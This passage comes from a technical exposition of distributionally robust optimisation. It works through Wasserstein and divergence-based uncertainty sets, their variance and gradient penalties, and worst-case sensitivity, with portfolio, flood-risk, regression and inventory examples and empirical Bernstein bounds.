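For the earlier observations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with the forecast $x=4$ and squared-error loss, the slopes are 6, 4, 2, 0 and 12 in absolute value. For $p=2$ the penalty uses their root mean square, $\sqrt{40}\approx6.32$, so a radius of 0.1 should raise the mean loss from 10 to 10.632. The exact worst case is $(\sqrt{10}+0.1)^2\approx10.642$. In the worst distribution the observation at 10 moves 0.19 further out, and the one at 4 does not move. For $p=\infty$, where no observation may move more than $r$, the penalty uses the average absolute slope, 4.8. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) links this last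 case to adversarial training, in which a neural network learns from examples altered slightly to raise its loss.

The formula needs the loss to be smooth, and it must not grow too fast far from the data. Theorem 8.7 of Kuhn and colleagues has three conditions:

- Over long distances the loss rises by at most a constant times the $p$-th power of the distance.
- The gradient changes at a limited rate, so that $\|\nabla\ell(z)-\nabla\ell(z')\|_*\le L\|z-z'\|$.
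- The averages of $\|\nabla\ell\|_*^q$ and $\|\nabla\ell\|_*^{2q-2}$ are finite, which is automatic for a sample.

The growth condition rules out the squared error for any order below 2. At order 1, moving a fraction $\epsilon$ of the probability a distance $r/\epsilon$ adds about $r^2/\epsilon$ to the mean loss. This grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks, so the worst case is infinite for every radius. Gao and colleagues allow a rougher gradient, which can change in proportion to a power $\kappa\le1$ of the distance, provided that $p\ge\kappa+1$.

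These results hold for one decision at a time. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) bounds the error at order 2 by $Lr^2$ for every decision that shares the constant $L$. In the forecasting example $L=2$, so the bound is 0.02, and the actual error is 0.01. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) studies the optimal value directly, assuming that the gradient is continuous and grows no faster than the $(p-1)$-th power of the data, and that solutions converge as the radius shrinks. The optimal value then rises at a rate equal to the gradient penalty at the non-robust solution. If several decisions tie for the smallest mean loss, the rate is the smallest of their penalties, so a little robustness breaks the tie in favour of the decision with the flattest loss.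 These conditions involve only polynomial moments, while a KL ball needs exponential ones.

The next term in the expansion depends on curvature. For a single uncertain number and $p=2$, the formula in Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, becomes

$$\frac{r^2}{2}\,\frac{E_P[\ell''\,(\ell')^2]}{E_P[(\ell')^2]},$$

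the average second derivative, weighted towards the places where the loss is steep. (For a KL ball, the next term depends on the skewness of the loss.) Sauldubois assumes a nominal distribution without point masses and, in the simplest case, a strongly concave loss, so the theorem does not cover a sample. It happens to give the right answer for the squared error, $r^2=0.01$.

### Order 1 and the steepest slope

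At order 1 the average distance moved is at most $r$, and no movement can raise the loss by more than its Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{lip}(\ell)$, the steepest slope between any two points, times the distance. This gives

$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P)\le r}E_Q[\ell]\le E_P[\ell]+r\,\mathrm{lip}(\ell)$$

for every radius. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the two sides are equal if the loss is convex and the data can take any value. Gao's condition is that the loss approaches its steepest slope infinitely far away in some direction. If the data can take only a limited range of values, the worst case may be well below the bound.

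The distributions that come close to the bound can be strange. Consider the hinge loss for classifiers, $\max(0,1-t)$, where the margin $t$ is positive if the prediction is right. Suppose that every training example has a margin of 3, and that moving an example a distance $d$ can lower its margin by up to $d$. The loss and its slope are then zero at every example. The worst-case loss at order 1 is still exactly $r$, because moving a tiny fraction $\epsilon$ of the examples a distance $r/\epsilon$ gives a mean loss of $r-2\epsilon$. Order 2 limits the mean squared distance to $r^2$, which rules out such long moves. The worst distribution then moves a fraction $r^2/16$ of the examples a distance of 4, and the mean loss is only $r^2/8$. For $r=0.1$, the worst-case loss is 0.1 at order 1 and 0.00125 at order 2.

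The order of the Wasserstein distance therefore determines whether the penalty depends on the data. At order 1, the penalty can be the steepest slope of the loss anywhere, even where there are no observations. At higher orders, it is an average of the slopes at the observations.

Both kinds of penalty can be hard to use directly. Kuhn and colleagues note that computing the Lipschitz constant can be NP-hard even for a convex loss, and that gradient penalties can make a convex problem non-convex. The robust objective remains convex if the loss is convex in the decision.

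### Steep losses and variable losses

Suppose a town loses nothing in a year when the river stays below 4.5 metres and 100 when it rises above 5.5 metres, with the loss increasing smoothly in between. In half the years on record the river peaked at 2 metres, and in the other half at 8. The loss has mean 50 and standard deviation 50. A χ² ball of radius 0.005 gives a worst-case expected loss of 55, because it includes distributions in which floods are more frequent than in the record.

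The loss is flat at both 2 and 8 metres, so the gradient penalty is zero. An order-2 Wasserstein ball with a radius of 0.1 metres adds at most 0.16 to the expected loss, because a river level must move at least 2.5 metres before the loss increases. Such a ball protects the town against errors in measuring the river, but hardly at all against a run of lucky years in the record.

Suppose a fund returned exactly 2 per cent in each of the last ten years. The variance is zero, and every χ² or KL ball contains only the record, so the worst-case return is 2 per cent at any radius. A Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ also contains distributions with lower returns, so the worst case is $2-r$ per cent. Bartl and colleagues make the same comparison for a distribution concentrated on one point, where their penalty is the slope at that point. They also suggest using the gradient penalty to measure how easily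 small changes to a neural network's inputs can mislead it.

The difference affects decisions too. In the forecasting problem, the order-2 worst case is $(\sqrt{E_P[(x-\xi)^2]}+r)^2$ for every forecast $x$, so the best forecast is the average, 4, at every radius. The χ² penalty raised it to 4.3. (An order-1 ball has a similarly small effect on an inventory problem in which the penalty is the same for every order quantity.)

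If we know the mean of $\xi$, we can exclude from the ball any distribution with a different mean. For a single uncertain number at order 2, the penalty is then $r$ times the standard deviation of the slope, because a displacement with mean zero doesn't change the expected loss when the slope is constant. Bartl and colleagues apply this to a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share price starts at 1, the option's payoff has slope 0 below the fixed price and 1 above it, so the penalty is $r\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the option pays out.

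### Linear losses and the return of the standard deviation

A portfolio with weights $x$ and returns $\xi$ has the loss $-x^\top\xi$, whose gradient is $-x$ everywhere. Moving every observation by the same vector attains the bound, so for any order $p\ge1$ and any radius

$$\sup_{W_p(Q,P)\le r}E_Q[-x^\top\xi]=-E_P[x^\top\xi]+r\,\|x\|_*.$$

With the Euclidean norm the penalty is the length of the weight vector, and the variances and correlations of the assets do not matter. They matter if we measure distance in units of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which we assume to be invertible:

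$$\|z\|=\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}.$$

To find the dual norm, write $z=\Sigma^{1/2}u$, so that $\|z\|$ is the Euclidean length of $u$. Then $x^\top z=(\Sigma^{1/2}x)^\top u$, and its largest value over $u$ of length 1 is the length of $\Sigma^{1/2}x$. Hence

$$\|x\|_*=\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x},$$

which is the standard deviation of the portfolio return. The radius now has no units, and a radius of 0.6 lets the expected return of any portfolio fall by 0.6 of its standard deviation.

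The two distances give different portfolios. The table again uses the two independent funds from the Markowitz comparison, A (−4 or 16 per cent) and B (−2 or 8 per cent), whose standard deviations are 10 and 5. The covariance-scaled radius is a tenth of the Euclidean one, so that the two penalties are equal for an investor who holds only A.

| Euclidean radius | Share in A | Covariance-scaled radius | Share in A |
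|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0.3 | 100% |
| 4 | 81% | 0.4 | 56% |
| 6 | 69% | 0.6 | 40% |
| 10 | 61% | 1.0 | 31% |
| very large | 50% | very large | 20% |

The Euclidean penalty pushes the investor towards equal weights, because an error of one percentage point is equally plausible for either fund. The covariance-scaled penalty pushes towards the portfolio with the lowest variance, because larger errors are plausible for the more volatile fund. Under either penalty, if the investor chooses to hold both funds, they have the same expected return under the worst distribution. This return is 0.53 per cent at a Euclidean radius of 6 and 1.2 per cent at a covariance-scaled radius of 0.6.

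The covariance-scaled penalty equals that of a χ² ball of radius $r^2/2$, but for different reasons. Suppose a fund has returned 1 or 21 per cent equally often and a deposit pays 1 per cent. The fund's mean return is 11 per cent and its standard deviation is 10, so a penalty of 1.1 standard deviations gives it a score of 0, below the deposit's 1. The standard-deviation formula is wrong here for a χ² ball, because no reweighting of the fund's past returns can bring its expected return below 1 per cent. It is right for a covariance-scaled Wasserstein ball, which contains distributions in which the fund returns −10 or 10 per cent. Whether it is sensible to prefer the deposit depends on whether the fund could do worse than it ever has.

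If the loss is not linear, scaling by the covariance gives the penalty $r\sqrt{E_P[\nabla\ell^\top\Sigma\nabla\ell]}$ at order 2, rather than $r$ times the standard deviation of the loss. When $P$ is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, this penalty is at least $r$ times the standard deviation by the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, with equality only for linear losses. For a sample with gaps, such as the flood record, the penalty can be far smaller than $r$ times the standard deviation.

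### A Markowitz portfolio with a norm penalty

An investor may also want protection against errors in the variance itself. Blanchet, Chen and Zhou (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection with Wasserstein Distances*, minimise the worst-case variance of a portfolio over an order-2 ball around the sample, subject to a floor $\alpha$ on the worst-case expected return. They prove that this is the same problem as

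$$\min_x\;\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma_nx}+r\|x\|_*\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i=1,\qquad \mu_n^\top x\ge\alpha+r\|x\|_*,$$

where $\mu_n$ and $\Sigma_n$ are the sample mean and covariance. (Their parameter δ limits the squared distance, so $r=\sqrt\delta$.) The objective is the empirical standard deviation plus a norm of the weights.

The 2018 preprint of the same title (Blanchet, Chen and Zhou) derives this through duality, but the triangle inequality gives the same objective. Moving the returns by $\Delta$ changes the portfolio return by $x^\top\Delta$, whose root mean square is at most $r\|x\|_*$. The standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, so the worst case is at most $\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma_nx}+r\|x\|_*$. Equality holds when the displacement moves each portfolio return away from the mean in proportion to its distance from the mean. With half the portfolio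 in each fund above and $r=1$, the worst-case standard deviation is 6.30, up from 5.59. An order-1 ball would not work here, because moving a small probability far enough can make the variance arbitrarily large.

The displacement that maximises the variance and the one that minimises the mean are different, and each leaves the other quantity unchanged, so an investor who guards against them separately, as in Hu's portfolio problem, is doubly protected. If we instead take the worst case of the mean loss plus $\gamma$ standard deviations, the length of a single displacement must be divided between the two, and the penalty is $r\|x\|_*\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}$. With $\gamma=1$ that is 1.41 times $r\|x\|_*$, compared with 2 times for separate protection. Bartl and colleagues print the multiplier as $\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, which must be a misprint, since the penalty would then shrink as the weight $\gamma$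 on the standard deviation grew.

Fund managers often add a norm penalty by hand to avoid overfitting or to hold fewer stocks, and Blanchet and colleagues offer their theorem as a justification for this. In a back-test on 100 S&P 500 stocks for 2000–2017, their portfolios had average returns at least as good as those of the standard models they compared, including Markowitz's, with much less variability. Plain Markowitz optimisation was a weak competitor because they had 108 data points for the 100 stocks, which made the estimated covariance matrix nearly singular. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that their method of choosing the radius relies on having many more observations than stocks.

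### Regression and classification

The triangle inequality also turns robust regression into a well-known method. Suppose we predict an outcome $y$ from features $z$ by $\beta^\top z$, and only the features can move. At order 2 the worst-case mean squared error is

$$\left(\sqrt{E_P[(y-\beta^\top z)^2]}+r\|\beta\|_*\right)^2$$

at every radius, a result that Bartl and colleagues credit to earlier work by Blanchet and co-authors. If distance is the largest change in any feature, $\|\beta\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. Minimising the expression is then the square-root lasso, a form of regression that can set some coefficients exactly to zero. The Euclidean distance gives a relative of ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients without setting them to zero.

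Bartl and colleagues calculate how far the coefficients move for a small radius. Let $D$ be the matrix of average products of the features, $\beta_0$ the least-squares coefficients and $s$ the root-mean-square residual. The robust coefficients are approximately

$$\beta_0-r\,s\,D^{-1}h(\beta_0),$$

where $h(\beta_0)$ is the vector of signs for the square-root lasso and $\beta_0/\|\beta_0\|_2$ for the Euclidean distance. With uncorrelated features of unit size, $s=2$, $r=0.1$ and coefficients of 3 and 0.5, the lasso version subtracts 0.2 from each and gives 2.8 and 0.3. The Euclidean version multiplies both by 0.934 and gives 2.80 and 0.47. In a simulation with 2,000 observations and ten features, the approximation was very close to the exact lasso solution.

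Gao and colleagues prove a similar equivalence at order 1 for losses that depend on the data through a linear predictor and whose steepest slope is $L$. For classification with fixed labels, the worst-case loss is the mean loss plus $rL\|\beta\|_*$. This result covers the hinge and logistic losses, and so the penalties in support vector machines and regularised logistic regression. If labels can also change, the equivalence fails, though the robust problem may still reduce to a convex programme. For regression in which both the features and the outcome can move, the penalty is $rL\max(\|\beta\|_*,1)$. When $\|\beta\|_*$ is below 1, changing the outcome raises the loss more than changing the features, so the penalty is constant and does not shrink the coefficients.

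### When is the penalty exact?

The gradient formula is only an approximation for most losses. Huang, Li and Mao (2026), in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, find which losses give an exact penalty at every radius by working out when a ball of distributions of the data can be replaced with a ball of distributions of the loss, which is a single number. In one dimension the worst-case mean is the mean plus the ball's radius, so whenever the replacement is valid, the penalty is the radius of the data ball times the loss's steepest slope.

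For orders above 1 and the expected loss, they prove that the replacement is valid for all nominal distributions and radii if and only if

$$\sup_{\|y\|\le\epsilon}\ell(\xi+y)-\ell(\xi)=\mathrm{lip}(\ell)\,\epsilon\qquad\text{for every }\xi\text{ and }\epsilon>0.$$

In other words, from any starting point there must be a way to climb at the steepest slope for any distance. A convex loss has this property only if it is a maximum of linear functions whose gradients all have the same dual norm. The absolute error $|x-\xi|$ has this form, but the hinge loss does not because it is flat for large margins. The hinge penalty can still be exact for a particular sample, for example if every margin is below 1.

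At order 1, every convex loss with a finite Lipschitz constant qualifies, which is why many known exact results use that order. The squared error needs a separate theorem because its slope is unbounded. Huang and colleagues show that the worst-case root mean square of a non-negative convex loss equals its nominal value plus a constant times the radius if and only if the loss is the positive part of such a maximum of linear functions. The absolute residual $|y-\beta^\top z|$ has this form, so the square-root lasso is exact.

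An exact reduction of this kind is harder to obtain for nonlinear classifiers. Because the label may be positive or negative, the classifier's output must be able both to rise and to fall at the steepest slope from every point. With the Euclidean norm, only linear functions can do this, and for a neural network no exact reduction holds for all distributions and radii.

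## What do other uncertainty sets penalise?

A small χ² or KL ball adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean loss, and a small Wasserstein ball adds a multiple of a typical slope of the loss. In both cases the penalty comes from the rate at which the worst-case expected loss rises when the set begins to grow. In *Worst-case sensitivity*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020) named this rate and calculated it for several other sets.

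Take a family of sets $\mathcal U(r)$ that contains only the nominal distribution $P$ at $r=0$ and grows with $r$. The worst-case sensitivity of a loss is

$$S(\ell)=\lim_{r\downarrow0}\frac{\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U(r)}E_Q[\ell]-E_P[\ell]}{g(r)},$$

where $g(r)$ is $\sqrt r$ for smooth divergences and $r$ for the other sets in this section. For small $r$ the robust objective is therefore about $E_P[\ell]+g(r)\,S(\ell)$. For a smooth divergence with $\varphi''(1)=1$, the sensitivity is $\sqrt2$ times the standard deviation.

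### Why sensitivity measures spread

Gotoh and colleagues (2026) prove that worst-case sensitivity has the three properties of a generalised measure of deviation: adding a constant to the loss does not change the sensitivity, multiplying the loss by a positive factor scales the sensitivity by the same factor, and the sensitivity is zero only for a constant loss.

The first two properties hold because an expected value shifts and scales with the loss under every distribution in the set. For the third, suppose the loss varies. Reweighting $P$ by $1+t(\ell-E_P[\ell])$, with a small positive $t$, raises the expected loss by $t\,\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]$. The sensitivity is therefore positive if the set contains this reweighting for some $t$ of order $g(r)$. It does if $\mathcal U(r)$ contains all reweightings within distance $r$ of $P$, and the distance is convex, continuous, zero only at $P$, and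 of order $t^k$ for a reweighting of size $t$. Then $g(r)=r^{1/k}$, with $k=2$ for smooth divergences and $k=1$ for the sets below.

Wasserstein sets also allow the observations to move, so the theorem does not apply to these sets. The fund with ten identical returns had a positive Wasserstein penalty, and the flood loss had an order-2 gradient penalty of zero despite its large standard deviation.

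### Total variation, likelihood caps and tail averages

Total variation adds up the absolute changes in probability, $\sum_i|q_i-p_i|$. If this sum may be at most $r$, the opponent can move $r/2$ of the probability. The most harmful move is from the smallest loss to the largest, which raises the expected loss by $r/2$ times the range. The sensitivity is therefore half the range, and the losses between the extremes have no effect on the penalty. For the sample 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the sensitivity is 4.5. With $r=0.1$, the loss of 10 gets weight 0.25, the loss of 1 gets 0.15, and the worst case is 4.45. The formula is exact up to $r=0.4$, where the loss of 1 has no weight left.

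Kuhn and colleagues halve the sum, so the penalty is $r$ times the whole range. Their ball also lets probability move to possible outcomes that are not in the sample. If a loss of 100 were possible, the range in this example would be 99 instead of 9, and if the loss had no upper limit, the worst case would be infinite.

A likelihood cap allows no outcome to become more than $1+r$ times as likely as before. Gotoh and colleagues call this a budgeted set. The worst distribution multiplies every weight by $1+r$ and takes the extra probability from the smallest loss, which raises the expected loss by $r$ times the mean minus the smallest loss. In the sample the sensitivity is $4-1=3$. The robust objective can also be written as

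$$(1+r)\,E_P[\ell]-r\,\min\ell,$$

so of two decisions with the same mean loss, it favours the one whose best outcome is worse.

For any $r$, the worst case under the cap is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level $1/(1+r)$, where the CVaR at level ε is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. At $r=0.25$ this is the average of 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4.75. With $n$ equally weighted observations, the sensitivity formula is exact only up to $r=1/(n-1)$, which is 0.25 in this example. Beyond that radius, the worst case rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

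A set that targets the other end of the distribution mixes $P$ with the distributions that define CVaR. The opponent must leave $1-r$ of the probability distributed as in $P$ and can concentrate the remaining $r$ on the worst fraction ε of outcomes. The worst case is exactly

$$(1-r)\,E_P[\ell]+r\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon[\ell]$$

for every $r$ from 0 to 1, so the sensitivity is the tail average minus the mean. For the worst fifth of the sample it is $10-4=6$.

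The table repeats the calculation for the reflected sample 7, 6, 5, 4 and −2, whose long tail is on the side of small losses.

| Uncertainty set | Worst-case sensitivity | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 7, 6, 5, 4, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth divergence | √2 × standard deviation | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Total variation | half the range | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Likelihood cap | mean − smallest loss | 3 | 6 |
| Mixture with the worst fifth | average of worst fifth − mean | 6 | 3 |
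| Mixture with the worst half | average of worst half − mean | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Only the two samples within a row are comparable, because $r$ has a different meaning for each set. The standard deviation and the range do not distinguish between a long tail of large losses and a long tail of small ones. The likelihood cap gives a higher penalty when a few outcomes are unusually good, while the mixture with the worst fifth gives a higher penalty when a few are unusually bad. The mixture with the worst half is symmetric, because its sensitivity equals the average distance of the losses from their median.

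Gotoh and colleagues also bound these measures in terms of the standard deviation when all observations have equal weight. Half the range is at least the standard deviation, and the tail average exceeds the mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$ standard deviations. For the worst fifth, this limit is 2 standard deviations, or 6.32 in the sample, and the actual excess is 6. Their bound for the likelihood cap is $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations, which grows with the sample size, so in large samples the cap may lead to very different decisions from the other sets.

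### Sets that fix only the mean and covariance

The bound on the tail average reappears when a decision-maker knows the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a loss and nothing else. The value-at-risk (VaR) at level ε is the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most ε. El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry (2003), in *Worst-Case Value-At-Risk and Robust Portfolio Optimization*, showed that its largest value over all distributions with these two moments is

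$$\mu+\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\;\sigma .$$

This follows from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. The probability that a loss is at least $\tau$ standard deviations above its mean is at most $1/(1+\tau^2)$, and setting this bound equal to ε and solving for $\tau$ gives the coefficient. At the 5 per cent level the coefficient is $\sqrt{19}\approx4.36$, compared with 1.64 for a normal distribution. Under the worst-case distribution, the loss is 4.36 standard deviations above the mean with probability 0.05 and 0.23 standard deviations below it otherwise.

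The worst-case CVaR has the same value, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound for χ². CVaR averages over the worst fraction ε of outcomes, so it is an expectation with likelihood ratio $1/\varepsilon$ on those outcomes and zero elsewhere. The reweighted distribution has χ²-divergence $\frac12(1/\varepsilon-1)$, and setting $r$ to this value in the bound of $\sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations gives the coefficient above. Li (2016), in *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures*, extends the result to any risk measure that averages the quantiles of the loss with weights $w(u)$ that never decrease towards the worst outcomes. The worst case is then $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\int_0^1 w(u)^2du-1}$. Li's proof uses duality, but Cauchy–Schwarz also gives this formula.

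For a portfolio, where the loss is linear, these formulas are mean-standard-deviation objectives of the Markowitz kind. They hold without a small radius, but the coefficient on the standard deviation can be so large that the mean hardly matters. In the earlier problem with funds A and B, a coefficient of 4.36 puts about 22 per cent in A, close to the 20 per cent in the lowest-variance portfolio. The coefficient depends only on ε, so it does not shrink as data accumulate, unlike the penalty for a ball of radius $\rho/n$. Minimising the worst-case expected loss over the same set would add no penalty, because every distribution in the set gives a linear loss the same mean.

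Estimated moments contain errors, so the uncertainty set can let them vary too. Kuhn and colleagues report the worst case over all distributions whose mean and covariance lie within a distance $r$ of the estimates, measured by the order-2 Wasserstein distance between normal distributions with those moments. For portfolio weights $x$, this adds $r\|x\|_2/\sqrt\varepsilon$ to the worst-case VaR or CVaR at level $\varepsilon$, which is about $4.5\,r\|x\|_2$ at the 5 per cent level.

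Cai, Mao and Song (2026), in *Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management*, study a fund whose manager earns a bonus above a target return and may pay a penalty below it. They use uncertainty sets with fixed moments and sets with uncertain moments. The fund's net loss has a kink at the target, but the worst-case CVaR still has a closed form.

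### An inventory problem

Gotoh and colleagues show how much the choice of set can change a decision, using the example of a shop that orders stock before it knows demand. Each unit costs 2 and sells for 10, unsold units are worthless, and each unit of unmet demand costs the shop 4. They drew 100 demands from a mixture of two exponential distributions, one with mean 10 and probability 0.9 and one with mean 100 and probability 0.1. The shop orders 24 units under ERM, 44 under a χ² ball of radius 1.7, and 18 under a likelihood cap with $r=0.45$.

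Both changes follow from the sensitivities. If demand is far above the order, the cost is very high, and a larger order reduces it. The shop does best when it sells exactly what it ordered, at a profit of 8 per unit. A smaller order limits the total profit in that case, which reduces the gap between the mean cost and the lowest cost.

The table gives the expected cost and the two sensitivities under the mixture itself, so the figures differ a little from those in the sample of 100. Negative costs are profits.

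| Order | Chosen with | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Mean − lowest cost | Cost if demand is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | likelihood cap | −16 | 151 | 128 | 584 |
| 24 | ERM | −20 | 146 | 172 | 512 |
| 44 | χ² ball | −10 | 139 | 342 | 272 |
| 63 | mean and variance only | 11 | 145 | 515 | 44 |

The order of 18 has a smaller gap between mean and lowest cost than the ERM order but a larger standard deviation, so it is less robust than the ERM order if we judge robustness by a χ² ball. The order of 44 has a smaller standard deviation than the ERM order but a larger gap.

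The last row applies Scarf's method. The cost of ordering $x$ units when demand is $\xi$ is $2x-10\xi+14\max(\xi-x,0)$. If the shop knows only that demand has mean 19 and standard deviation 42.6, Scarf's bound says that expected unmet demand is at most

$$\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{(x-19)^2+42.6^2}-(x-19)\Big),$$

and the order with the smallest worst-case expected cost is about 63. The worst distribution for that order has a demand of about 2 with probability 6/7 and about 123 with probability 1/7. A hundred observations would easily rule it out, but the shop plans for it anyway and turns an expected profit of 20 into an expected loss of 11.

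An order-1 Wasserstein ball leaves the robust order at 24 over a wide range of radii. Its penalty is the radius times the steepest slope of the cost as demand varies. When demand is below the order, each further unit drop in demand costs 10, and when demand is above it, each extra unit costs 4. The steepest slope is therefore 10 for any order between the smallest and largest observed demands, so the penalty does not affect the choice among them. At very large radii the order moves outside the observed range, which Gotoh and colleagues do not consider sensible.

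### Choosing the set by its sensitivity

Researchers often compare uncertainty sets by the expected cost of the resulting decisions on new data. Anderson and Philpott (2022), in *Improving Sample Average Approximation Using Distributional Robustness*, do this for total variation, smooth divergences, a CVaR-based set and a Wasserstein set. Gotoh and colleagues object that expected cost alone does not measure robustness, which the method is supposed to provide. They suggest solving the ERM problem first, examining its loss distribution, and choosing a set whose sensitivity depends on the part of that distribution that makes the mean fragile. In the inventory problem, the ERM cost has a long upper tail, so they reject the likelihood cap and use the χ² ball.

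Plotting the mean against the sensitivity for many radii then shows the trade-off between average profit and robustness. In their sample, a radius of 0.114 reduces the standard deviation by a tenth, from 149 to 134, and lowers the average profit from 13.2 to 10.3. Increasing the radius to 1.7 reduces the standard deviation only to about 132, while the profit falls to 3.3. Another option is to change the problem itself, for example with a contract under which the supplier takes back unsold units for 0.75 each in return for a fair upfront fee. For an order of 44, this contract lowers the standard deviation by 4 per cent and leaves the expected cost unchanged. The effect is small partly because the contract pays out when demand is low, and the highest costs occur when demand is high.

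In the inventory problem, KL, total variation and a mixture with the worst tenth produce the same range of orders as χ², because the decision is a single number. A portfolio has many weights, so different sets can lead to different decisions. With 1,082 monthly returns on 30 industry portfolios, Gotoh and colleagues minimised the worst-case CVaR at the 10 per cent level. The sensitivity of a CVaR depends on the spread within the tail. For total variation it is proportional to the gap between the largest loss and the VaR, and for the likelihood cap it is the CVaR minus the VaR. Each set gave the best trade-off for its own sensitivity, but also reduced the other's. In a logistic regression on the records of 299 heart-failure patients, seven sets gave nearly the same trade-off between mean loss and standard deviation.

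The sensitivities describe very small sets, but the sets in the inventory example are large. For an order of 44, the standard-deviation formula is exact only up to a radius of about 0.08, far below the 1.7 used in the example. With 100 observations, the formula for the likelihood cap is exact up to $r\approx0.01$, and the example uses 0.45, where the shop minimises its average cost over the worst 69 per cent of outcomes. The orders moved in the direction the sensitivities suggest, but this is not guaranteed for large sets.

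Some sensitivities are also hard to estimate. The range of a sample tends to grow with the number of observations. For normally distributed losses, it averages about 3 standard deviations with 10 observations, 5 with 100 and 6.5 with 1,000. A total variation penalty with a fixed $r$ therefore tends to increase with the sample size, even though the true distribution has not changed.

We also cannot infer from the shape of the loss distribution which errors in the model are likely. The long tail of high costs led Gotoh and colleagues to a larger order, which is right if high demand is more common than the record suggests. If the product is going out of fashion, demand is more likely to be lower than the record suggests. A shop that ordered 44 units would lose 88 if demand vanished, whereas one that placed the ERM order would lose 48.

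## What does a standard-deviation penalty guarantee in empirical risk minimisation?

Uncertainty about the distribution is one reason to penalise variance. Statisticians arrived at the same penalty by asking how far the average loss in a sample can fall below the true expected loss. This gap can be larger when the loss has higher variance, so a reliable upper bound on the expected loss has to include a variance term.

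### How far a sample average can fall short

Take losses between 0 and 1, independent observations, and one decision fixed in advance. Let $\bar\ell$ be the average loss on the sample and $\delta$ the probability of error that we accept. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

$$E_{P_0}[\ell]\le\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The allowance here depends only on the range of the losses. A loss that is nearly always close to 0.3 gets the same allowance as one that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, although the first has a far more accurate sample average. Bennett's inequality instead uses the true variance $\sigma^2$ and gives an allowance of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)/n}+\ln(1/\delta)/(3n)$, which we cannot compute because we do not know $\sigma^2$.

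Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, put the sample variance $s^2$ in its place (dividing by $n-1$) and proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$E_{P_0}[\ell]\le\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

This is the empirical Bernstein bound. Its proof combines Bennett's inequality with a limit on how far the sample standard deviation can fall below the true one, $\sigma\le s+\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/(n-1)}$. Each part fails with probability at most $\delta/2$, hence the 2 inside the logarithm. Substituting the limit for $\sigma$ in Bennett's inequality adds about $2\ln(2/\delta)/n$ to the $\ln(2/\delta)/(3n)$ already there, which gives the coefficient $7/3$.

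The table gives the allowance above the sample average at 95 per cent confidence for a loss with variance 0.01 (standard deviation 0.1).

| Observations | Hoeffding | Bennett (variance known) | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.034 | 0.114 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.0025 | 0.0036 |

With 1,000 observations the empirical Bernstein allowance is less than half of Hoeffding's. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) says that estimating the variance loosens the bound relatively little overall. That is fair for 10,000 observations, but at 1,000 the allowance is still twice Bennett's, because its last term is as large as its standard-deviation term. At that sample size, Hoeffding's bound is tighter if the sample variance is above about 0.12. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Bounds for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*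 (2025) notes that the leading term does not match Bernstein's inequality even in the limit, and names later bounds that do. At 95 per cent confidence the two leading terms differ by about 11 per cent.

The standard-deviation term has the same form as the penalty from a χ² ball of radius $\rho/n$, with $\rho=\ln(2/\delta)$. For 95 per cent confidence, $\rho$ is about 3.7.

### A bound for every decision at once

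These bounds hold for a decision chosen before seeing the data, but an optimiser chooses afterwards and tends to pick decisions whose sample averages happen to be too low. With a thousand decisions and $\delta=0.05$, up to 50 of the separate bounds could fail on average, and the chosen decision's bound is more likely than others to fail. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026), which applies Maurer and Pontil's theorem to a predictor fitted in many steps, notes that a bound for one fixed predictor would not be enough because the predictor depends on the training sample.

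For $K$ decisions, we can let each decision's bound fail with probability $\delta/K$, so the chance of any failure is at most $\delta$. This replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2K/\delta)$. In the example with 1,000 observations and a sample variance of 0.01, the allowance rises from 0.017 to 0.039 for a thousand decisions and to 0.060 for a million. The corresponding Hoeffding allowances are 0.070 and 0.092.

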